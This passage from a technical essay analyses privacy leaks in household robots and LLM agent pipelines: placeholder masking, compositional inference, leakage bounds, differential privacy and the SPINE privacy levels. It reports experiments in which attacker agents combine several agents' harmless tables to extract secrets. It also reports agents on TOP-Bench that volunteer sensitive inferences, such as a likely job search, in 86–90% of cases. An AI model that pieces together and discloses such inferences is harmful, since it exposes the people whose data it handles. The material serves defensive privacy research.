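One way to protect cloud memory from its operator is to keep private values on the local device. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) motivates this design with earlier attacks on agents' memory that reached success rates of 69% and 75%. Like *P2Skill*, it uses a small local model to replace private details, here with labelled placeholders such as EMAIL_1, and restores them when an answer comes back. The cloud stores and searches the placeholders as long-term memory, so the device keeps its table of real values between sessions.

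The small model sorts details into four levels. The lowest covers ordinary preferences and habits, which MemPrivacy does not mask. The second covers anything that can identify or trace a person, such as a name or an address. The third covers details that could cause serious harm, including health records and precise trajectories. The highest covers passwords and other secrets that a thief could use immediately. Users can choose to mask only the top two levels.

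The best version of Chen and colleagues' model scored 86% on F1, against 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, on their own test set, which has an unusual number of private details in each conversation. It scored 94% on a more typical set. F1 here gives partial credit for finding the right words, level and type, so it does not directly measure the share of details missed. Using the placeholders reduced memory systems' performance by at most 1.6%. The best version of the model took about two seconds per message on Chen and colleagues' harder set using a data-centre processor, and would be slower on a robot's computer.

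Chen and colleagues define the privacy risk as

$$\Pr\big(\exists s \in S : s \in \mathcal{A}(X_{\text{safe}}, Y_{\text{safe}}, M_{\text{safe}})\big),$$

the probability that an attack $\mathcal{A}$ recovers at least one private detail $s$ from everything the cloud holds, namely the masked messages, the masked answers and the masked memory. This is a good definition, because it covers inference as well as direct disclosure. But to assess the risk, they measured how well the small model finds private details. That tests whether the masking works as intended, and leaves open what an attacker could infer from correctly masked text.

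An attacker could infer quite a lot from stored text even when placeholders hide the private values. In the tablets errand, the cloud might store "Fetch MEDICATION_1 from the bedroom", which conceals the drug but reveals that someone takes one. MemPrivacy reuses a value's placeholder in later sessions because the memory would be much less useful otherwise, so the provider can count the doses, as it could with "object A". MemPrivacy also leaves habits in plain text, which would include a preference for cups with two handles and a lid.

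MemPrivacy's consistent placeholders preserve the kind of connection that Yang and colleagues had to break to reduce disclosure. MemPrivacy also does not address the leak that MemJoin measures. If the cloud model unnecessarily writes CLINIC_1 into a message to a letting agent, the user's device will replace the placeholder with the clinic's name.

### How long to keep a trace

A company that deletes recordings sooner has less to leak. If Energize Lab had deleted conversations after a day, Azdoufal would have found a small fraction of the 13 million, and the insider in the tremor example learns far less from a week of logs than from a month. But a short retention period also has to cover everything derived from the recordings, because deleting a transcript achieves little if a profile still describes the speaker as isolated. Chen and colleagues add that deleting an agent's stored memories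 may not remove information that has already passed into other processes or a model's weights. Customers also have no easy way to check that a company has deleted anything, as the promises to Eiliko's owners showed.

However, records may be needed to find out what went wrong after an accident. Fan and colleagues propose that a robot in a bathroom wipe its working memory when the task ends, but a bathroom is also a likely place for someone to slip while holding the robot's arm. Without a record, nobody could establish whether the robot moved too early, the model misunderstood a request to wait, or the resident simply fell. The manufacturer, the model provider and the resident's family would each have their own explanation, and the lack of evidence might suit the companies.

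Investigating a privacy breach also requires records. DJI could say that the activity it observed came mainly from researchers because it had some record of it. A company that deletes its access logs along with its recordings can't rule out an earlier intrusion by someone else. Access logs reveal much less about the household than video does, so there is a good case for keeping them longer. Any records a company keeps must also be hard to alter, because a record that an outsider can edit is poor evidence. Azdoufal, for example, could rewrite an Eiliko's memory.

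A compromise for accidents is to overwrite the trace continuously and save the last few minutes only after an event such as a collision, a fall or an unusual force on the arm. For a collision, the saved trace could often leave out the video and keep positions, speeds, forces and the software version. However, this method loses the evidence when harm doesn't trigger a save. If the robot brings the wrong tablets and the resident falls ill four days later, the robot will have recorded a normal handover and overwritten it. The investigator would need the transcript of the request and the picture of the label, which are also the two records that reveal most about the resident's health.

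## Why protecting each stage separately fails

A manufacturer could check each record of the tablets errand before storing it, and keep the transcript, object list, plan or execution trace only if that record alone reveals little about the resident's health. Most of the protections described so far work this way, on one kind of data at a time. But an insider with access to the log can read all four records together.

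### Four weak clues

As an invented example, suppose the insider initially thinks there is a 1% chance the resident has Parkinson's disease. Each stage leaves one clue in the log. A clue's likelihood ratio is how many times more often it appears in the records of people with the disease than in the records of people without it.

| Stage | Clue in the record | Likelihood ratio | Probability after this clue alone |
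|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A request for tablets | 3 | 2.9% |
| Perception | A cup with two handles and a lid | 4 | 3.9% |
| Planning | An order to hold the packet for up to 30 seconds | 5 | 4.8% |
| Interaction | Three attempts at the handover | 3 | 2.9% |

No clue lifts the probability above 5% by itself, so a manufacturer that set its limit at 5% would approve all four records.

The clues are conditionally independent if one clue makes another neither more nor less likely, both among people with the disease and among people without it. In that case, the insider can multiply the starting odds of 1 to 99 by all four ratios:

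$$\frac{1}{99} \times 3 \times 4 \times 5 \times 3 = \frac{180}{99} \approx 1.8,$$

which is a probability of about 65%.

The separate checks miss this because each one assumes the observer starts at 1%. An insider who has read the other three records is already at about 27% before reading the plan, which then raises the figure to 65%. Testing a single stage leaves out what the observer has already learned from the others.

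However, clues from the same errand are rarely independent. The planner may have set the long wait because earlier handovers failed. The three attempts would then add nothing to what the plan reveals, so the insider should drop the last factor of 3, which leaves a probability of about 38%. If the other three records all just repeated information in the plan, the four together would reveal no more than the plan alone, and the manufacturer's check would have given the right answer.

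Dependence between clues can also make the leak worse. Suppose the cup appears in 40% of homes where someone has the disease and 10% of other homes, where it usually belongs to a small child. Failed handovers occur in 30% and 10% of these homes, respectively. If the two clues were independent, they would appear together in 12% and 1% of homes, a ratio of 12. But suppose the robot never hands things over in a home with a small child and puts them on a table instead. A failed handover then rules out a child as the reason for the cup, so the two clues might appear together in only 0.2% of homes without the disease. The ratio for the pair becomes 60, and the four records together give a probability of about 90% that someone in the home has the disease, even though each clue on its own is as weak as before.

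### What several records reveal together

A likelihood ratio describes the evidence in one home. To describe how much a design reveals on average, researchers use mutual information, which builds on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of a secret $S$ is

$$H(S) = -\sum_s P(s) \log_2 P(s).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A disease that affects 1% of people has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, because someone who always guesses "no" is nearly always right. The mutual information between the secret and a record $Y$ is the uncertainty that the record removes:

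$$I(S;Y) = H(S) - H(S \mid Y).$$

Here $H(S \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after someone has read $Y$. The result is zero if the record reveals nothing about the secret and $H(S)$ if it reveals everything. A small result can therefore still mean that the secret is fully revealed. For example, a limit of 0.1 bits per stage would allow a single stage to reveal every resident's diagnosis, since the diagnosis contains only 0.08 bits.

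For the records of four stages, the chain rule gives

$$I(S;Y_1,Y_2,Y_3,Y_4) = I(S;Y_1) + I(S;Y_2 \mid Y_1) + I(S;Y_3 \mid Y_1,Y_2) + I(S;Y_4 \mid Y_1,Y_2,Y_3).$$

Each term measures what one record adds about $S$ for someone who has read the earlier ones. Testing the second stage separately measures $I(S;Y_2)$ instead of $I(S;Y_2 \mid Y_1)$. This overstates the added leakage if the second record repeats the first, and understates it if the two records together reveal more than the sum of what each reveals alone.

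In the most extreme case, every separate test shows zero leakage, but the records together reveal the whole secret. Suppose a resident asks equally often for reading glasses ($S=0$) and tablets ($S=1$). Before each errand, the robot's software tosses a fair coin $R$ to decide which object is called A and which B. The placeholder in the plan is then $S \oplus R$, where $\oplus$ (XOR) gives 0 if the values are equal and 1 if they differ.

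| Request, $S$ | Coin, $R$ | Placeholder in the plan, $S \oplus R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses (0) | 0 | A (0) |
| Glasses (0) | 1 | B (1) |
| Tablets (1) | 0 | B (1) |
| Tablets (1) | 1 | A (0) |

Someone who reads only the plan sees A half the time, whatever the resident wanted. Someone who reads only the coin tosses learns nothing about the request. Someone with both can look up the answer:

$$I(S;R) = 0, \qquad I(S;S \oplus R) = 0, \qquad I(S;R,\,S \oplus R) = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

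So limiting each separate leak, even to zero, does not limit the total. The case is artificial, but a robot that uses placeholders needs a table of what they stand for. If a debugging log includes that table, an insider can undo the protection.

### A bound for a chain of agents

Engineers would like to calculate the total leak of a pipeline from a limit on each stage. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, attempt this for software agents that work one after another. Agent $i$ receives the previous agent's output $O_{i-1}$, some ordinary input $D_i$ and a secret $S_i$ of its own, and produces an output $O_i$. Each agent may leak at most $\varepsilon_i$ about its own secret, so $I(O_i;S_i) \leq \varepsilon_i$. The theorem then limits what the last output reveals about all the secrets:

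$$I(O_N;S_1,\dots,S_N) \leq \sum_{i=1}^{N} 2^{N-i}\,\varepsilon_i.$$

With four agents and a limit of 0.1 bits each, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the weighted total is 1.5 bits. Asif and Amiri take the doubling to mean that later agents amplify an early leak, and conclude that the first agents need the strongest protection.

The theorem assumes that the secrets are independent of each other and that anything a later output reveals about an earlier stage has passed through the outputs in between. Neither assumption suits a robot in a home. One diagnosis can influence the request, the objects in the room, the plan and the handover, and the stages also share a map, a clock, a user profile and notes from earlier errands.

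A shared input is enough to make the formula useless. Let the first agent's ordinary input contain a random bit $R$, and let its output be $S_1 \oplus R$, which reveals nothing about $S_1$. If the second agent's ordinary input contains the same $R$, it can compute

$$(S_1 \oplus R) \oplus R = S_1$$

and output the first agent's secret. The second agent reveals nothing about its own secret, so both values of $\varepsilon$ are zero and the formula gives a limit of zero, but a full bit has leaked. This does not disprove the theorem, whose second assumption rules out the shared bit. It does mean that the theorem gives no protection in a home where stages share context.

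If each agent's inputs are independent of everything earlier, the doubling is unnecessary. By the chain rule, what the last output reveals consists of two parts. The part about the last agent's own secret is at most $\varepsilon_N$. The part about the earlier secrets cannot exceed what the previous output already revealed about them, because processing data with unrelated inputs cannot add information. Repeating the argument back to the first agent gives

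$$I(O_N;S_1,\dots,S_N) \leq \sum_{i=1}^{N} \varepsilon_i.$$

The limit for four agents falls from 1.5 bits to 0.4, and each agent contributes equally to it. Asif and Amiri's proof uses the same facts, but in an order that counts early leaks more than once. The doubling comes from the proof, so it is not evidence that agents amplify leaks.

Both formulas also apply only to an observer who sees just the last output. Suppose the first agent outputs a random bit and the second outputs the XOR of that bit and its own secret. Neither output alone reveals anything about the secret, but an insider who finds both in the log can recover it, even though the agents' inputs were independent.

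### What the experiments on agent chains measured

Asif and Amiri also trained chains of two to five small language models, with and without a penalty for leaking. A small neural network estimates each leak by learning to tell real pairs of outputs and secrets from shuffled ones. Training penalises each model according to the estimate for its own output and secret. The table shows the results for chains of LLaMA 7B models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Each cell gives the figure without the penalty, then the figure with it.

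| Agents in the chain | Average leak per agent | Attacker failed to infer the secret | Ordinary questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 → 0.06 | 42% → 81% | 95% → 89% |
| 3 | 0.70 → 0.08 | 33% → 78% | 93% → 87% |
| 4 | 0.90 → 0.10 | 26% → 74% | 90% → 84% |
| 5 | 1.05 → 0.14 | 21% → 70% | 87% → 81% |

The penalty worked well against the leaks it targets but lowered accuracy by about six percentage points. Without it, the average leak grew as the chain got longer, even though the fourth agent was supposed to remove private information and the fifth was supposed to check compliance.

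Asif and Amiri present this growth as support for their theorem, but the theorem concerns what the last output reveals about all the secrets together. In the experiments, they averaged what each agent revealed about its own secret, a quantity the theorem takes as given. The penalty also considers only what each agent reveals about its own secret. It would be zero in the XOR example, so it is another way of protecting each stage separately.

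The secrets in the medical test were also technical items, such as numerical summaries of private prompts, rather than patients' diagnoses. The accuracy figures are surprisingly high given that the unprotected chain of five agents had an average prediction error (cross-entropy) of 1.88, worse than the 1.61 a model would score by giving five possible answers equal probability.

A second test used PrivacyLens, a benchmark that checks whether an agent's actions respect privacy norms. Its secrets were therefore closer to those a household robot might reveal. In chains of four agents, the penalty cut the leak rate from 73% to 34% with Qwen 2B and from 75% to 45% with LLaMA 3B.

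### When privacy guarantees add up

Differential privacy still provides a guarantee when several releases are combined, although a weaker one, and engineers can calculate how much weaker. A calculation is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, or about 10.5% when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. This holds whatever else an observer knows, including the results of earlier calculations, so engineers can add the $\varepsilon$ values of separate releases to get a guarantee for all of them together.

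For 1,000 releases at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, addition gives a total of 100. A result called advanced composition gives a lower total for $k$ releases if the designer accepts a small probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)} + k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1).$$

With $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the two terms are about 16.6 and 10.5, so the total is about 27. This is much better than 100 but still useless as a guarantee, since $e^{27}$ is more than 500 billion. The actual leak may be far smaller, because the formula gives only an upper limit.

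A robot that fetches tablets twice a day and exports four records each time reaches 1,000 releases in about four months. To keep the total at 1 over that period, the manufacturer would have to lower $\varepsilon$ to about 0.006 per release. The usual method adds random noise in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, so it would need about 17 times as much noise.

Differential privacy also suits some of a robot's data better than the rest. A manufacturer could use it to publish how often its robots fall, because one household hardly affects the total. But a plan for one resident has to depend on that resident's request. If the software protected the request at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the robot would have to be almost as likely to go to the bedroom when the resident wanted a newspaper from the hall as when the resident wanted something from the bedroom.

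Other parts of the pipeline would need other protections, such as rules about who may open a file. Lahjouji and Colaco say the most important technical gap in agent privacy is the lack of a way to combine such protections into one guarantee. Differential privacy can add up the privacy loss from its own releases, but no existing framework can give a single guarantee for a task that combines a privacy budget, an access rule and a protected search.

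### Older results on combining safe parts

Many anonymisation methods have no rule for calculating the combined privacy loss from several releases. Under $k$-anonymity, for example, each person in a published table must share identifying details, such as age group and postcode, with at least $k-1$ others. In 2008, Srivatsava Ranjit Ganta, Shiva Kasiviswanathan and Adam Smith described how such tables fail when two organisations publish data about some of the same people without coordinating. They called this a composition attack.

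Suppose an attacker knows that a 68-year-old neighbour has been a patient at two hospitals. The first hospital's table puts her in a group of patients with Parkinson's disease, asthma or diabetes. The second puts her in a group with Parkinson's disease, migraine or gout. If each table lists her main long-term illness, it must be Parkinson's, the only illness in both groups, even though each hospital met its own privacy standard. Ganta and colleagues showed that several refinements of $k$-anonymity were vulnerable to the same attack, while differential privacy resisted it.

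The same could happen with a robot's cloud planner and its log store in place of the two hospitals. The planner might receive a description that fits ten small containers in the house, and the log might hold one that fits ten objects near the bed. If only the packet of tablets fits both descriptions, someone who obtains both can identify it.

Computer security researchers had found this problem twenty years earlier. In the late 1980s, Daryl McCullough showed that two components that each keep their confidential inputs secret can leak them once connected. In a version of his example, each component sends and receives confidential messages and publicly reports whether the total number of messages is odd or even. Because each component sends a random number of messages, its report reveals nothing about what it received.

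When the two components exchange messages, both totals include every one of those messages, so the random part cancels out. If one report is odd and the other even, an odd number of confidential messages must have come from outside. The exchanged messages play the same role as $R$ in the XOR case.

McCullough proposed a stricter property, called restrictiveness, which a system has if all of its connected components have it. Whether a robot built from four secure components is secure therefore depends on which property the engineers proved for each one, and proving that each leaks nothing on its own is not enough.

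### How software agents leak facts that no single source contains

Experiments with software agents show that combined leaks also occur in working systems. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* tested an attacking agent that questions several other agents, each holding one table that is harmless on its own. In an example from the paper, one table links customer numbers to names, another links the numbers to purchases, and a third lists insurance claims. Together they reveal that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, so he may be worried about his heart.

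The study used 119 scenarios, with both secrets that the agents should protect and harmless facts that also require several tables. The attacker received a correct plan for combining the answers, so the results approximate the worst case. The researchers then compared several defences:

- In the theory-of-mind defence, each agent estimates what the questioner already knows and refuses if its answer would complete a secret.
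- In the collaborative defence, the agents share a record of past questions and answers, and any one of them can block a reply.
- As a comparison, a single agent votes several times on each reply and refuses if any vote is against it.

| Model that defends | Defence | Secret stayed safe | Harmless fact obtained | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Step-by-step reasoning only | 31.1% | 68.9% | 21.7% |
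| | Theory of mind | 88.8% | 57.1% | 49.0% |
| | One agent votes repeatedly | 97.1% | 57.4% | 57.4% |
| | Collaborative | 86.5% | 70.2% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Step-by-step reasoning only | 34.1% | 65.9% | 20.5% |
| | Theory of mind | 96.6% | 52.9% | 50.6% |
| | One agent votes repeatedly | 92.7% | 61.0% | 56.1% |
| | Collaborative | 89.9% | 69.7% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | Step-by-step reasoning only | 70.5% | 63.6% | 44.3% |
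| | Theory of mind | 94.2% | 61.6% | 59.3% |
| | One agent votes repeatedly | 81.1% | 65.6% | 52.2% |
| | Collaborative | 88.0% | 66.3% | 57.8% |

Step-by-step reasoning gave Qwen and Gemini no real protection. The questioner obtained 68.9% of the secrets from Qwen and the same share of the harmless facts, so the other 31.1% of secrets probably stayed safe because of ordinary mistakes, not refusals. Gemini shows the same pattern.

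The theory-of-mind defence protected most secrets but also blocked more harmless questions. The collaborative defence gave the best balance with Gemini. With Qwen, repeated votes by one agent did about as well, so collaboration may not be the main reason for the improvement.

All three of these defences also relied on a list of the combinations that count as sensitive. Given that list and the earlier questions, but no special defence, GPT-5 protected 92.1% of secrets and Qwen only 29.8%. A strong model may therefore be able to prevent combined leaks if it has such a list. But a household robot would need a list for each resident, and the list itself would be sensitive. The collaborative defence would also create a shared record of everything the stages had released, which an insider could exploit.

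### Agents that combine the clues themselves

A robot's own planner may combine clues from different sources without any attacker. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* measures this with TOP-Bench, a set of 1,000 invented cases. In one illustration, a user asks an assistant to prepare an expense report for a manager. The assistant reads a restaurant charge, a calendar entry for lunch, a contact card that identifies the guest as a competitor's recruiter, and a search about whether non-compete agreements are valid. It then mentions in the report that the user may be looking for a new job.

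In each case, the conclusion must be sensitive, and some combination of tool results must support it, but no single tool's result may be enough. The researchers started from this secret conclusion, split it into two to five clues, and placed each clue in a result that the agent also needed for its task. They then wrote an innocent request that the agent could complete without stating the secret.

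The six agents completed 98.0% of the tasks and leaked the secret in 88.6% of cases. Leak rates ranged from 86.4% for GPT-5.4 to 90.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Secrets leaked more often when they were split across more results, from 78.7% with two results to 93.4% with five. Splitting a secret into smaller pieces therefore did not protect it from an agent that had to read them all.

The leaks depended little on obvious hints. Even in the third of cases whose results shared the fewest words with the secret, the leak rate was 82.3%. Instructions to disclose only what the task required, or to follow privacy law, lowered the average leak rate across four models from 89.4% to 86.7% at best. These instructions worked better when the models could reason first, but the lowest rate was still 69.8%. Extra training reduced Qwen3-32B's leak rate from 78.4% to 64.8% on a separate set of cases, and the model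 completed almost as many tasks as before.

These rates do not measure how often assistants leak secrets in ordinary use, because the researchers built every case to contain one. They also used a language model to judge the answers, although people who checked a sample agreed with its judgments about 90% of the time. All the agents are older than today's strongest models. Even so, the agents connected scattered clues while performing a routine task, which weakens the hope that such clues are safe because nobody will bother to connect them.

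A household robot could make the same mistake if a resident asked it to write a note for a new cleaner. To explain where things belong, the planner might read the transcript, the object list and the record of failed handovers. It might then ask the cleaner to leave the two-handled cup within reach "because of the Parkinson's", although nobody had told it about the disease. In the MemJoin tests, agents also disclosed facts that they had to piece together from several conversations.

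### What nobody has measured in robots

The evidence for combined leaks comes from software agents, and equivalent measurements for robots are missing. Gong and colleagues report that researchers in robot security and privacy have a limited understanding of compositional risks, which may arise when components that are trustworthy individually are connected. These risks are hard to detect or trace to a cause, they note. They also find that most privacy protections cover only one module or one kind of leak, and that researchers have no shared benchmark for comparing them.

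Lahjouji and Colaco reach a similar conclusion about software agents. In their survey, existing controls cover compositional leaks and inferences drawn over a whole session the least. Each benchmark they reviewed focuses on one place where data can leak, such as a database or an agent's memory. An agent could pass all of these tests and still read a value from a database, write it to memory and later send it to another agent.

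Robot studies are similarly limited in scope. Fan and colleagues, who argue for protecting the whole pipeline, say current solutions are largely confined to single stages. Xu and Ayday's study of perception exports excludes speech, transcripts and conversation history. Other researchers have attacked prompts, routes, trained policies or network traffic, but no published study appears to give one attacker the records of all four stages from the same errands and measure what those records reveal together.

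Researchers could run such a study with existing kinds of robot. They could simulate a few hundred errands in homes with invented residents, store the records from each stage, and train attackers on each stage separately and on all four together. The difference in performance between the joint attacker and the best single-stage attacker would show how much combining the stages adds. The hard part would be inventing residents whose requests, belongings and movements are realistically related. If the researchers made the clues independent, they would build the 65% from the tablets example into their results, and if they made every clue repeat the same fact, they would find no combined leak.

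### Whether strong protection at each stage could be enough

For a single errand, protecting each stage separately can work if the protection is strong enough. If every clue had a likelihood ratio of 1.2 instead of 3 to 5, four independent clues would raise the probability of Parkinson's from 1% to only about 2%. Removing a record altogether also helps. Without the plan, the insider in the tablets example would estimate the probability of Parkinson's at 27% instead of 65%, and without the plan and the execution trace, at about 11%.

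But a robot repeats its errands, so weak clues accumulate, as the fumbled handovers did over a month. If all the clues were independent and pointed the same way, 26 of them with a ratio of 1.2 would raise the insider's estimate from 1% to over 50%. At four clues per errand and two errands a day, the insider would have that many in less than four days. Real clues would usually take longer, but the log may cover years.

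The manufacturer could also reply that most observers never see all four records. A cloud planner that receives only a prompt cannot connect it to a cup in the kitchen, so protecting the prompt may be enough against that provider. This is a good reason to store the records in different places under separate control. Separation doesn't help against an insider who can open the whole log, and it stops helping if two companies share their data or merge.

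Even the strongest limit on each stage can fail if the stages are tested separately. In the XOR example, each record alone has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, the strongest possible result, but the two together reveal everything. A limit on each stage is reliable only if it holds for an observer who already has the other stages' records. To check this, the manufacturer would have to test the whole pipeline: the transcript alone, then the object list against an attacker who has the transcript, then the plan against an attacker who has both, and finally the execution trace against an attacker who has the other three.

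## Controls that cover the whole pipeline, and what they cost

A manufacturer that finds a leak by testing all four records together must then stop it. Fan and colleagues propose SPINE (Secure Privacy Integration in Next-generation Embodied AI), a framework that gives the robot one privacy level at a time and uses that level to control all four stages. Other methods attach restrictions to the data themselves, or hide the data from the computers that process them.

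### One privacy level for all four stages

SPINE defines each level $L$ by four items:

$$P_L = \{S, I, C, \Phi\}.$$

$S$ is the scenario, $I$ is the information flow that the level permits, $C$ is the control that enforces it, and $\Phi$ is the robot's main objective.

| | L1 (public) | L2 (internal) | L3 (confidential) | L4 (restricted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, $S$ | Park | Office corridor | Private office | Bathroom or bedroom |
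| Permitted flow, $I$ | Anything may go to the cloud | Local and cloud, without faces or number plates | Local processing | Nothing leaves the robot |
| Control, $C$ | None | Anonymisation | Sanitising | Isolation |
| Objective, $\Phi$ | Best performance | Efficient navigation | Privacy before efficiency | Essential safety functions |
| Instruction | Cloud model receives the full command | Same, with a local log | Robot replaces sensitive words | Robot processes the command in its own TEE |
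| Perception | Full colour and depth images | Masked faces and plates, full depth | Narrower view, masked background | LiDAR or sparse depth, cameras possibly off |
| Planning | Shortest path | Path on an anonymised map | Detours around private zones | Little movement, sensors turned away from beds |
| Interaction | Full logs for debugging | Visual logs without identifying features | Encrypted logs for one session | Temporary memory, wiped after the task |

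The highest level that any stage triggers governs the whole robot:

$$L = \max(L_{\text{instruction}}, L_{\text{perception}}, L_{\text{planning}}, L_{\text{interaction}}).$$

In the tablets errand, the resident might give the command in the living room, which is L2. The name of a medicine could raise the level to L3, and the bedroom raises it to L4. The robot then stays at L4 until the triggering condition clears or someone audits it.

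This rule fixes one weakness of protecting stages separately. If the camera detects a private room, the planner and the log become stricter too. At L4, however, the errand would probably fail, because LiDAR can help a robot avoid the bed but can't read the label on a packet.

### What pixelation costs a robot that has to navigate

Fan and colleagues tested one of SPINE's controls on a simulated robot that followed written directions through buildings. They pixelated its colour images with a strength $K$, where $K=1$ leaves the images unchanged, and measured how often the robot reached its destination. They also measured success weighted by path length (SPL), which gives less credit for roundabout routes:

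$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ell_i)}.$$

For trip $i$ of $N$, $s_i$ is 1 if the robot succeeds and 0 if it fails, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest route, and $p_i$ is the distance the robot travelled. A robot that succeeds after travelling 12.5 metres, when the shortest route is 10 metres, scores 0.8 for that trip. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful trips.

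| $K$ | Success, seen buildings | SPL | SPL ÷ success | Success, unseen buildings | SPL | SPL ÷ success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.660 | 0.600 | 0.91 | 0.510 | 0.430 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.628 | 0.541 | 0.86 | 0.587 | 0.495 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.460 | 0.340 | 0.74 | 0.360 | 0.270 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.396 | 0.257 | 0.65 | 0.377 | 0.258 | 0.68 |
| 32 | 0.392 | 0.258 | 0.66 | 0.340 | 0.237 | 0.70 |

In buildings the system had seen in training, pixelation at $K=8$ lowered success from 0.66 to 0.46 and SPL from 0.60 to 0.34. Most of the decline occurred between $K=4$ and $K=8$, which supports Fan and colleagues' claim that performance can drop abruptly when a control removes the landmarks a robot relies on.

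Fan and colleagues explain the drop less convincingly, suggesting that heavy pixelation breaks the link between perception and planning, so the robot moves somewhat like a random walker. At $K=8$ the efficiency of successful trips fell only from 0.91 to 0.74, which means that routes went from roughly 10% to 35% longer than the shortest one. A robot wandering at random would rarely do so well, although the remaining successes may have been the easier trips. Fan and colleagues also think the written directions kept the success rate from falling further, but they did not test the robot without directions, so the coarse colours that remained could explain this equally well.

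In unseen buildings, the success rate rose from 0.510 to 0.587 with mild pixelation at $K=4$. Hiding detail should not help a robot navigate, so the unprotected run may have scored low by chance. The paper gives one figure for each setting, without margins of error. If chance can move the success rate by 0.08, the drop of 0.15 at $K=8$ in the same buildings is also uncertain.

Fan and colleagues then drove a wheeled robot around a 4-by-4-metre test area divided into four "rooms". It went straight from the living room to the kitchen (both L2). Before entering the study (L3), it had to pixelate its images or tilt its camera down. It was not allowed into the bedroom (L4).

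So this robot would refuse to fetch the tablets. The ban also conflicts with SPINE's own example of an L4 task, detecting falls in a bedroom. The researchers had set each room's level beforehand, so the test showed that a robot can obey the levels, but not that it can work out the right level when, for example, a guest arrives.

### Secrets that never trigger a higher level

The simulation measured how much performance the robot lost, but neither experiment measured how much less an observer learned. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that $K$ does not fully measure privacy. An attacker might still recognise a bedroom at $K=8$, in which case the robot's success rate would have fallen by 20 percentage points for very little privacy. Training a classifier on the pixelated images at each value of $K$ would have tested this.

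The highest-level rule also fails against the kind of leak that SPINE is meant to prevent. The maximum of several L2 ratings is L2, however many there are. A cup with two handles in the kitchen, a long wait at a handover in the living room and a trip at eight every morning could each be rated L2 but together suggest Parkinson's disease.

To catch this, the robot would need a cumulative budget as well as a level. One version would add up the cost of each new record $y_t$ and raise the level when the total passes a limit $\tau$:

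$$B_t = B_{t-1} + c(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}), \qquad B_t > \tau \;\Rightarrow\; \text{raise the level}.$$

The privacy loss $c$ is hard to calculate because it has to depend on the earlier records, so someone must estimate what an attacker could infer from every combination. *PlanTwin* keeps a budget for each object, which doesn't cover information that isn't tied to an object, such as a tremor. Fan and colleagues list leakage that accumulates over long tasks as an open question and suggest privacy budgets as future work.

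SPINE's level also describes the robot's current situation, not the data it carries. A robot that makes a map in the study at L3 may keep it for the rest of the session. When the robot returns to the living room, the level can drop to L2, which allows cloud processing, and the highest-level rule does not mark the map as coming from the study.

### Public places and the GDPR

Fan and colleagues match each level to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They label L1 "Not subject to the GDPR". They match L2 to Recital 26, on anonymous data, and L3 to the articles on personal data and impact assessments. L4 corresponds to the articles on specially protected data, such as health records, and on criminal convictions.

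The entry for L1 is wrong as a general rule. Article 2 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) covers automated processing of personal data and makes no exception for public places. A robot that films recognisable people in a park is processing personal data. The law also requires an impact assessment for large-scale, systematic monitoring of public areas, and a fleet of robots with cameras might well qualify. In their main text, Fan and colleagues make the milder claim that L1 settings typically involve no sensitive personal data under strict GDPR limits.

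According to the European Commission, the rules do not cover data that an individual processes for purely personal reasons or for activities at home, provided there is no professional or commercial connection. This exemption might apply to a resident whose robot keeps all its data in the house, but it would not apply to a company that receives the data.

The L2 entry is also too generous if it implies that blurring faces is enough. Recital 26, reproduced by the data-protection consultancy DATUREX, excludes information from data-protection rules only if nobody can still identify the person, taking into account the cost, time and technology needed to do so. A colleague might still recognise someone in an office corridor by their clothes, their height and the desk they walk to.

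Levels based on rooms can also be too low for the data. The request "Fetch my tremor tablets" reveals health information whether the resident makes it in the bedroom or the park.

The law may change, but its definition of personal data probably won't. In October 2026, EU governments agreed on a negotiating position for reforms that keeps the existing definition, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Negotiations on the final text were still to come.

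### Objections to strict privacy controls

Fan and colleagues expect some researchers to object that a young field should put capability first, and that strict privacy rules could cut robots off from the computing power they need. Others would rather train a model to respect privacy than impose boundaries between stages, since those boundaries could undo the benefits of end-to-end training. Many users prefer cloud robots because they respond faster than robots that rely on their own hardware.

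Fan and colleagues give all of them the same answer. A robot acts in the physical world, where it can do irreversible harm to people's safety and the privacy of their homes, so its design has to provide verifiable guarantees rather than rely on the model to behave well.

This is a good answer to those who favour learned behaviour, because in the EAPrivacy tests GPT-5 could recognise privacy problems that it often failed to avoid in its own plans. It is a weaker answer to those who put capability first, because a robot that sees less may also be less safe. Fan and colleagues themselves warn that aggressive restrictions can lead to collisions.

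They compromise on speed by allowing L1 and L2 tasks to use the cloud, while L3 and L4 tasks should run on the robot or in a TEE where possible. They count fetching an object in a private home as L3, so a household robot would often have to do without an ordinary cloud model.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches restrictions to data and carries them over to anything made from those data. It therefore avoids SPINE's problem with the map from the study. A common form of label is the set of people or companies allowed to read a record. If $R(x)$ and $R(y)$ are the permitted readers of $x$ and $y$, then a record $z$ made from both has

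$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y),$$

so only those who may read both sources may read the result. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) and *Flowsh* (2026) both use this rule for software agents, and both allow an agent to send data only if every recipient is a permitted reader.

In the tablets errand, it could work like this:

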